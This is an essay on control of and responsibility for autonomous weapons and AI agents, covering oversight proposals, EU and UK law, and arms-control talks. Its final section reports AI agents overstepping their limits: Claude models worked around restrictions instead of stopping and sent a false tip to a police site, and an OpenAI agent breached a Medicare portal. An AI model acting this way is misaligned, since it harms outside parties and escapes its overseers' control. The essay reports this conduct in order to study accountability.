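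Wood disagrees with the theory's founders, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, about the weapon itself. They concluded that autonomous weapons fail tracking, since they can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to enough of what matters around them. Wood replies that a thermostat can't respond to moral reasons either. If someone leaves her office cold when a sick colleague is visiting, she was forgetful, but the thermostat was still under her control. His opponents can answer that the system includes the woman as well as the thermostat, and that together they could have responded to the colleague's illness. But that answer works only while she can still turn the dial. After an unsupervised weapon has left, nobody can make it respond to something it wasn't built to detect.

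*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a group of Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine on 6 July 2026, beyond their operators' control. Their software had learned to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded, killing three people who were running for shelter nearby: Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime.

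The drones didn't track the most important reason against exploding there, which was that people were nearby. On Wood's account, however, those who launched them may well have had control, because they could choose the place, the time and the type of target. If they did, they exercised it recklessly, like someone who fires a gun into the air, Wood's own example of abused control. This is a good reason to blame them, even if no operator was present when the drones exploded. But it also shows that Wood's kind of control guarantees little. He treats it as a minimum condition for using a weapon, and adds that other moral and legal principles may still forbid using the weapon.

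His argument assumes that armies are trying to obey the law and that commanders know their weapons well. It also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, so it doesn't address Matthias's argument, which was about that type of machine.

### Setting an agenda for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues also want people to exercise control in advance, but over AI agents that work continuously rather than weapons that strike once. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a professor. If she approved every action, she might as well answer the messages herself, but if she only glanced at weekly totals, she could miss something important. The agent may have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary, and yet over a week it may have turned away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Like the judges in Cook County, she couldn't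 see the pattern by looking at any single decision.

What they call anticipatory oversight begins with a written agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider, such as the professor's duty to her students, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agenda puts her distal reasons into a form the agent can track. She then repeatedly inspects what the agent did, discovers what she forgot to mention, and revises the agenda.

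If she writes a careless agenda or never reads the records, she is at fault. If the software doesn't carry out a good agenda, its provider must answer for that. If everyone does their part and harm still occurs, she isn't to blame, but she must answer for it because, as Baum and colleagues argue, she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm.

Both proposals put control before the action, but they differ in what happens afterwards. Wood's commander can't intervene once the weapon has been launched. The professor's agent can stop and ask her questions, and she can correct its mistakes the following week. Her method depends on learning from errors. That is acceptable when the agent misses a meeting, but an army that improved its drones' instructions this way would be learning from bystanders' deaths. Baum and colleagues accept that people should wait to use an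 agent until they can inspect and correct it well enough.

They also admit that an agenda can exist only for appearances. A welfare office could write a fine document about protecting claimants and file a report every month without ever looking at who had lost their benefits. The test is whether inspection ever changes anything. If a review found that the system kept stopping payments to people with back wages, and the office went on using it unchanged, the agenda would only make the office look careful.

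Schwarz's deepest objection applies to both proposals. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, her September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She thinks of responsibility as a relation between people, in which someone who uses force must regard those it affects as human beings and not as data points. On this view, a commander could set every limit correctly and still be missing something if she thought only about heat and engine noise because those were what the weapon could detect. But she can also ask who lives in that square of the map and where they go when the sirens sound, and she has more time to do so the day before than an operator does with seconds left. If she doesn't ask, she is at fault, and that is a reason to hold her responsible.

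### One weapon, many judgements

Control in advance is rarely one person's work. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes it as a series of judgements by three groups. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator will see on the screen. Commanders decide whether to use a weapon, and set limits on its area, targets and time. Operators guide it, watch it and stop it if something goes wrong. Operators may have the least control, though the public tends to think of them as the main safeguard, because they get tired, trust the machine too much and can't keep up with its speed.

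This is more realistic than imagining a single person with a finger on a button, and it gives armies a reason to involve lawyers while engineers are still choosing the data. It also makes tracing harder to satisfy. A developer may know that her program confuses tanks with bulldozers, while the commander using it knows that there is a building site nearby. Together they know enough to prevent an accident, but neither knows enough alone. Tracing requires at least one person who does, so someone must have the job of combining what they know.

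### Chains of AI agents

Such a person is even harder to find when AI agents delegate to one another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider chains in which a person gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to B, which passes part of that to C. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent's zone covers almost anything that its safety training doesn't forbid. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass down a long chain without any agent questioning it.

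Suppose the welfare office's agent asks a contractor's agent to check Hallam's income, and the contractor's agent asks a payroll firm's agent. The payroll agent reports a payment marked "back wages". The contractor's agent was asked only for an amount, so it passes on only the amount. Each agent has done exactly what it was told, but the "back wages" label, the one detail that should have protected Hallam, has been lost. If ten careful agents in a row each have a 95 per cent chance of passing on an important detail, and their mistakes are independent, the detail reaches the end only about 60 per cent of the time.

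Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility should pass back up the chain of delegation. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and signs a report on it, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. If C makes a mistake that costs A money, B can't excuse itself by blaming C. A holds B liable, and B can try to recover the loss from C. The researchers also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

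Such a record would help investigators, but it wouldn't satisfy tracing. It could show that the amount came from the payroll firm's agent by way of the contractor's, even if no one had understood that the label might get lost. The signed reports have a similar weakness, because if B doesn't realise that the label matters, it will truthfully certify that C's work was complete.

For this reason, the most useful part of the proposal may be what Tomašev and colleagues call a liability firebreak. At certain points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. An agent can accept liability only in a limited sense, because a person or firm has to provide any money it pays out. If the contractor accepted liability for its agent, Hallam would at least know whom to sue, and the contractor would have a reason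 to find out what its agent leaves out.

Requiring a machine to stop and ask a human recreates the problem of the official who has ten seconds per file. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically, and they propose that agents interrupt people mainly when the stakes are high, the situation is uncertain or the action is irreversible. Someone has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. The office can pay back a benefit it has stopped, but by then Hallam may have lost her home.

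## What do current rules require, and what do they leave unanswered?

French law has restricted decisions by computer since 1978, when it barred courts from judging people's conduct on the basis of an automated profile. The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping Ruth Hallam's benefit has a legal effect, so the rule would cover her if her office decided "solely" by machine.

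### What "solely automated" means

A decision can count as "solely" automated even when a person takes part, according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. Without this requirement, an office could escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The official who approved the recommendation about Hallam in ten seconds would probably fail this test, and the law would then treat the decision as if the system had acted alone.

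Article 22 has large exceptions. An organisation may decide entirely by machine if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. In the third, the GDPR requires only that the authorising law include "suitable measures" to protect her. Welfare offices usually act under such a law, so whether Hallam can insist on human intervention depends on which measures her national parliament included.

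Germany's Social Code has a good version of these measures. A welfare office may issue a decision entirely by machine only if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The office must also consider important facts the claimant has supplied that the automatic procedure would miss, such as a letter explaining a lump sum. These rules would have protected Hallam without making anyone read thousands of routine files.

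In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to someone the court called OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that it only gave lenders information and they made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

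The court reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could refuse to explain it, arguing that it hadn't decided anything. On this reasoning, the supplier whose model flags Hallam's payment may have made a decision about her, even if an official clicks "approve" afterwards. The court didn't specify how much an official can rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. An office whose officials reject one flag in ten could argue that they, and not the supplier, decide.

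In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, because the person has to be able to understand the explanation. This is a legal form of answerability that doesn't depend on anybody being at fault.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations fully automate significant decisions in most cases, with stricter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that does this must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there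 is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, applied this test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings. A person is meaningfully involved if she can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved.

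Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their hiring decisions were not solely automated. Their software scored each applicant's suitability for the job, and managers were supposed to review the scores and choose whom to take forward. But the ICO often found that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates. In one of its examples, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green, and a manager can also read their answers. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens. She clicks on every red applicant but only glances at them before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

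In the same hiring round, a human can therefore choose who gets the job while a machine rejects other applicants. This is an understandable way for a busy manager to save time, but the rejected applicants get the least attention even though they have the most reason to complain. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely.

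The ICO also decided that helping to design the scoring, as managers and psychologists do, isn't enough to count as meaningful involvement, because they do this work long before any real decision and so can't change the result for a particular applicant. On the theory of tracking and tracing, by contrast, a designer who understands her system well can control decisions she never sees. Both views can be right, since the ICO's test determines which safeguards an applicant gets, and the theory concerns whether anyone controls the system. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decided why and how to use someone's data is still liable for the damage if it breaks the rules, even if no employee was involved.

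An employer can comply with the new law either by properly involving a person in every decision or by applying the safeguards. Article 22C therefore gives an applicant a right to human intervention only if no human was properly involved in the original decision. The moral right to a human decision that Tasioulas and others defend could likewise be a right to appeal to a human. But that appeal may come too late for someone like Hallam, who can lose two months' rent while she waits for an official to read her employer's letter.

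### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the design of the machine as well as its use. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
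- interpret the system's output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output; and
- stop the system.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign their oversight to people with enough training, competence and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and those employers use to select applicants. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

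Even then, Article 14 will require only that people be able to oversee the system, not that anyone look at each case. One trained supervisor with a dashboard might be enough for a whole welfare office. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

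The Act sets no minimum time for considering a case. Yet the review times of 1.2 seconds per case at Cigna and 20 seconds for the Israeli officer suggest that time often determines whether a reviewer can do more than rubber-stamp the result. Warning people about automation bias may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had been trained to check it.

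Hallam's original case would fall outside Article 14. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and the system that stopped her benefit applied an income limit set by a committee. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which divided annual income by 26, would probably fall outside it for the same reason, although simple software can do as much harm as a system that learns. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to both kinds of system if they operated in the EU, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

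### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake?

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow this. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but didn't receive it.

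Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it decided that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

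Air Canada was liable even though nobody at the company had taken part in the conversation. The tribunal also didn't need to decide who had written or approved the chatbot, because a company can be liable without any particular employee being to blame. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a firm can be held liable even when it lets a machine speak for it.

The ruling still depended on negligence. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the mistake had been a freak one, Moffatt might have lost, and Matthias's problem would have arisen in law. Strict liability would remove that problem. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and lost data,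 not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare or Hallam's benefit. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Control over weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, which fall mainly under the law of war (international humanitarian law). Governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether to add to that law. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and blinding lasers.

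On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report setting out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains the report's definition. A system counts as such a weapon if it can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the definition depends on what the system can do, an army can't avoid it by having a soldier watch a screen.

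Networks make the definition harder to apply. One sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. EJIL: Talk! points out that equipment that isn't a weapon could then count as part of one. It would also be hard to tell which of the people running the network could have stopped the attack.

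The report requires "control and human judgment", so that attacks comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. In their final week, the negotiators argued about the order of these words. Their December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to put "human" before both nouns. It also wanted to keep parts of the draft that allowed only humans to change a weapon's targets or mission and required that people be able to deactivate it.

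The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records why some governments wanted the new wording. Israel's delegate thought the old phrase could suggest that someone must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission or switch it on. The British delegate argued that human control is only one of the kinds of control an army may need. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

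Ireland proposed that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to contradict autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a position between the two. It argued that existing law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in each attack, but doesn't always require direct control over the weapon itself.

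The draft's measures set no maximum area or time for a weapon to operate, as the ICRC's delegate acknowledged. A drone could be under "control" whether it searched one field for ten minutes or a province for a week, depending on who was judging. Canada saw the measures as options to choose from according to the circumstances, whereas the ICRC saw them as a minimum for every weapon.

Hours before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate accepted the words "control and human judgment" on the understanding that they created no new legal standard and didn't require constant, direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Other governments may read the words differently, but the text is a set of proposals, so a court is unlikely to settle their meaning soon.

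The experts' idea of control is almost the reverse of the ICO's idea of involvement. The ICO says that someone who sets up recruitment software months before anyone applies isn't involved in the decisions, but several governments in Geneva wanted someone who sets a weapon's limits before launch to count as exercising judgement over the attack. A rejected job applicant in Britain thus has a stronger claim to a person's attention than someone in the path of a drone. The ICO protects an individual's claim to be considered, while the law of war aims to limit the harm done by each attack. Even so, the difference is hard to justify by the stakes, because the applicant can ask for a human afterwards and the person in the drone's path may not survive to do so.

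### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for a treaty, but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't create a serious risk of unlawful killings, because it would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

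The second would limit other autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a weapon finds it. A tank doesn't change in this way. (It may of course have a farmer standing next to it, so the limit reduces the danger without removing it.)

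These proposals rely less on advance judgement than Wood's does. Wood would let a commander decide whether an anti-tank weapon or a weapon against people was safe to use in a given place. The ICRC would not allow that choice for weapons against people, arguing that a commander can't know in advance who will surrender. This argument is strongest against a weapon that nobody can recall, since a person watching an attack by a recallable weapon could call it off. It supports a permanent ban less well, because machines may become better than frightened soldiers at recognising surrender. The ICRC also fears that such weapons will spread, and that concern doesn't depend on how accurate they are.

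### The Geneva conference

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch had judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, though Austria also wanted to start negotiating.

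The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to draw up an "instrument" and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding, the legal news service JURIST reported. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block a mandate. The conference's chair, a Swiss ambassador, defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

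*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico and NPR reports on how this happened. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m., after the countries that wanted a treaty had softened their demands for fear of getting nothing.

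Russia's delegate had agreed at the preparatory meeting in September that humans should control these weapons, but said each state should decide how. Russia argues that the law of war already applies in full, that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The argument from existing law is partly right, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. But it sets no specific limit on how long a commander may leave a weapon unsupervised, or how often it may misidentify a target. If each state settles these questions for itself, a commander who has followed a lax national rule can use it as an excuse. The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that some governments also see an accountability gap, because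 the law of war places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. But the law places no duties on rifles either, so whether there is a gap depends on whether it places the right duties on the people who use autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons might spare civilians by avoiding mistakes that a tired soldier at a checkpoint makes. That possibility gives governments a reason to require evidence of accuracy before they use such a weapon. A treaty could demand this evidence, so the possibility doesn't justify rejecting a binding rule.

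### American policy

In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An officer can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then chooses targets on its own.

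A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive also makes the people who authorise or operate these weapons responsible for using them with care and in line with the law of war. This assigns responsibility in advance, but to people who may know little about how the weapon was trained.

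Even the directive's terms are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The question has become more pressing because the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

### Two drone attacks

According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), drones have already killed people without anyone choosing the victims. About two years before it was published, ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, he said.

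If this is accurate, people chose the field and the drones selected the targets within it. The evidence comes mainly from the drones' manufacturer, who has an interest in making them sound formidable. He also doesn't say how the drones would have treated a medic or a surrendering soldier, though his phrase "everything will be dead" suggests they might not have been spared. Responsibility for these deaths is still easy to assign, because the people who launched the drones intended to kill whoever was in the field. Whether they did wrong depends on who was there and what they knew about it.

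For the Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the evidence that no human was in control is stronger, but the evidence that the drone chose to kill anyone is weaker. Investigators who examined it found that a commercially available Nvidia chip steered it, and they found no link to an operator. Software chose the route and probably which fuel tank to attack, but the deaths resulted from a navigation error, when the drone failed to clear a building.

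The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon under the experts' definition. Before they adopted it, in den Bosch explained that a weapon may fall outside the definition if the attackers choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that receives only a category, such as "fuel tanks", and chooses targets within it still meets the definition.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, and concludes that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable under current law. The treaty of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their drone kills unpredictably while out of contact. This is a serious weakness in criminal law, but it doesn't create a moral gap, because anyone who sends an experimental drone to blow up a petrol station can foresee that it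 may kill people who have stopped there.

The law of war also makes states responsible for what their forces do and requires them to pay compensation for violations. That rule assigned responsibility to Russia before the drone took off, although compensation is much harder to get from Russia than it was from Air Canada. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the experts' report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. If the navigation software was known to fail near tall buildings, its developers may deserve more blame than the crew that launched the drone.

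### Agents on other people's websites

AI agents have also acted on outside websites in ways that no one at the company running them intended. On 9 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had done this on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

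In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reported that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

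The two companies' cases resemble the drone attacks in one way, since people had set the machine going and nobody stopped it in time.

| Event | Who was present | Who could have foreseen it | Who has answered for it | Rule that assigned responsibility in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut | Nobody attending to each target; people chose the area | Those who launched the drones, who meant to kill | The maker has described it publicly | States are responsible for their forces |
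| Zaporizhzhia | Nobody in contact with the drone; people chose the type of target | Operators and commanders, as a risk | Prosecution of a commander is unlikely | The same, with nothing in the experts' report for developers |
| Police tip | Apparently nobody attending when the model sent it | Anthropic, as a type of risk | Anthropic, in a public report | General law only |
| Medicare breach | Apparently nobody who stopped the agent in time | OpenAI, as a type of risk | OpenAI, but the government learned of it months later | General law only |

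Neither company could have predicted the particular act. But a company that connects an agent to the live internet knows the agent may act on a real website, and the company can use a copy of the site or block forms that send messages. On Himmelreich's account of control over a risk, both companies were therefore answerable for what happened. They would be to blame if a careful developer would have taken the precautions they omitted, but the public facts don't establish whether one would have.

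Criminal law fits these cases badly. Pennsylvania punishes people who knowingly give the police false information to implicate someone, and Australia punishes those who intentionally access restricted data without permission. There is no sign that any employee did either. A prosecutor could charge the person who started the agent only by showing that she meant it to do this. If she didn't mean it to, charging her anyway would put her in a moral crumple zone.

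The civilian rules don't fit these cases any better. Article 22 of the GDPR and Britain's Article 22A protect people when an organisation makes a decision about them, and Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems with certain high-risk uses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was making a decision about the Philadelphia police or Australian patients. Their agents' actions affected people who had no dealings with the company, didn't know an agent was involved and had no one to complain to.

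Moffatt's case offers the simplest remedy. If an airline is responsible for its chatbot's answer, a court could also treat an agent's messages and intrusions as the company's own. Victims would then know whom to sue, but only once they knew what had happened. The Philadelphia police could not have traced the tip to Anthropic by reading it, and a family could have waited two months for news of a lead that a machine had made up. A rule for agents would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents and tell the people affected within days.
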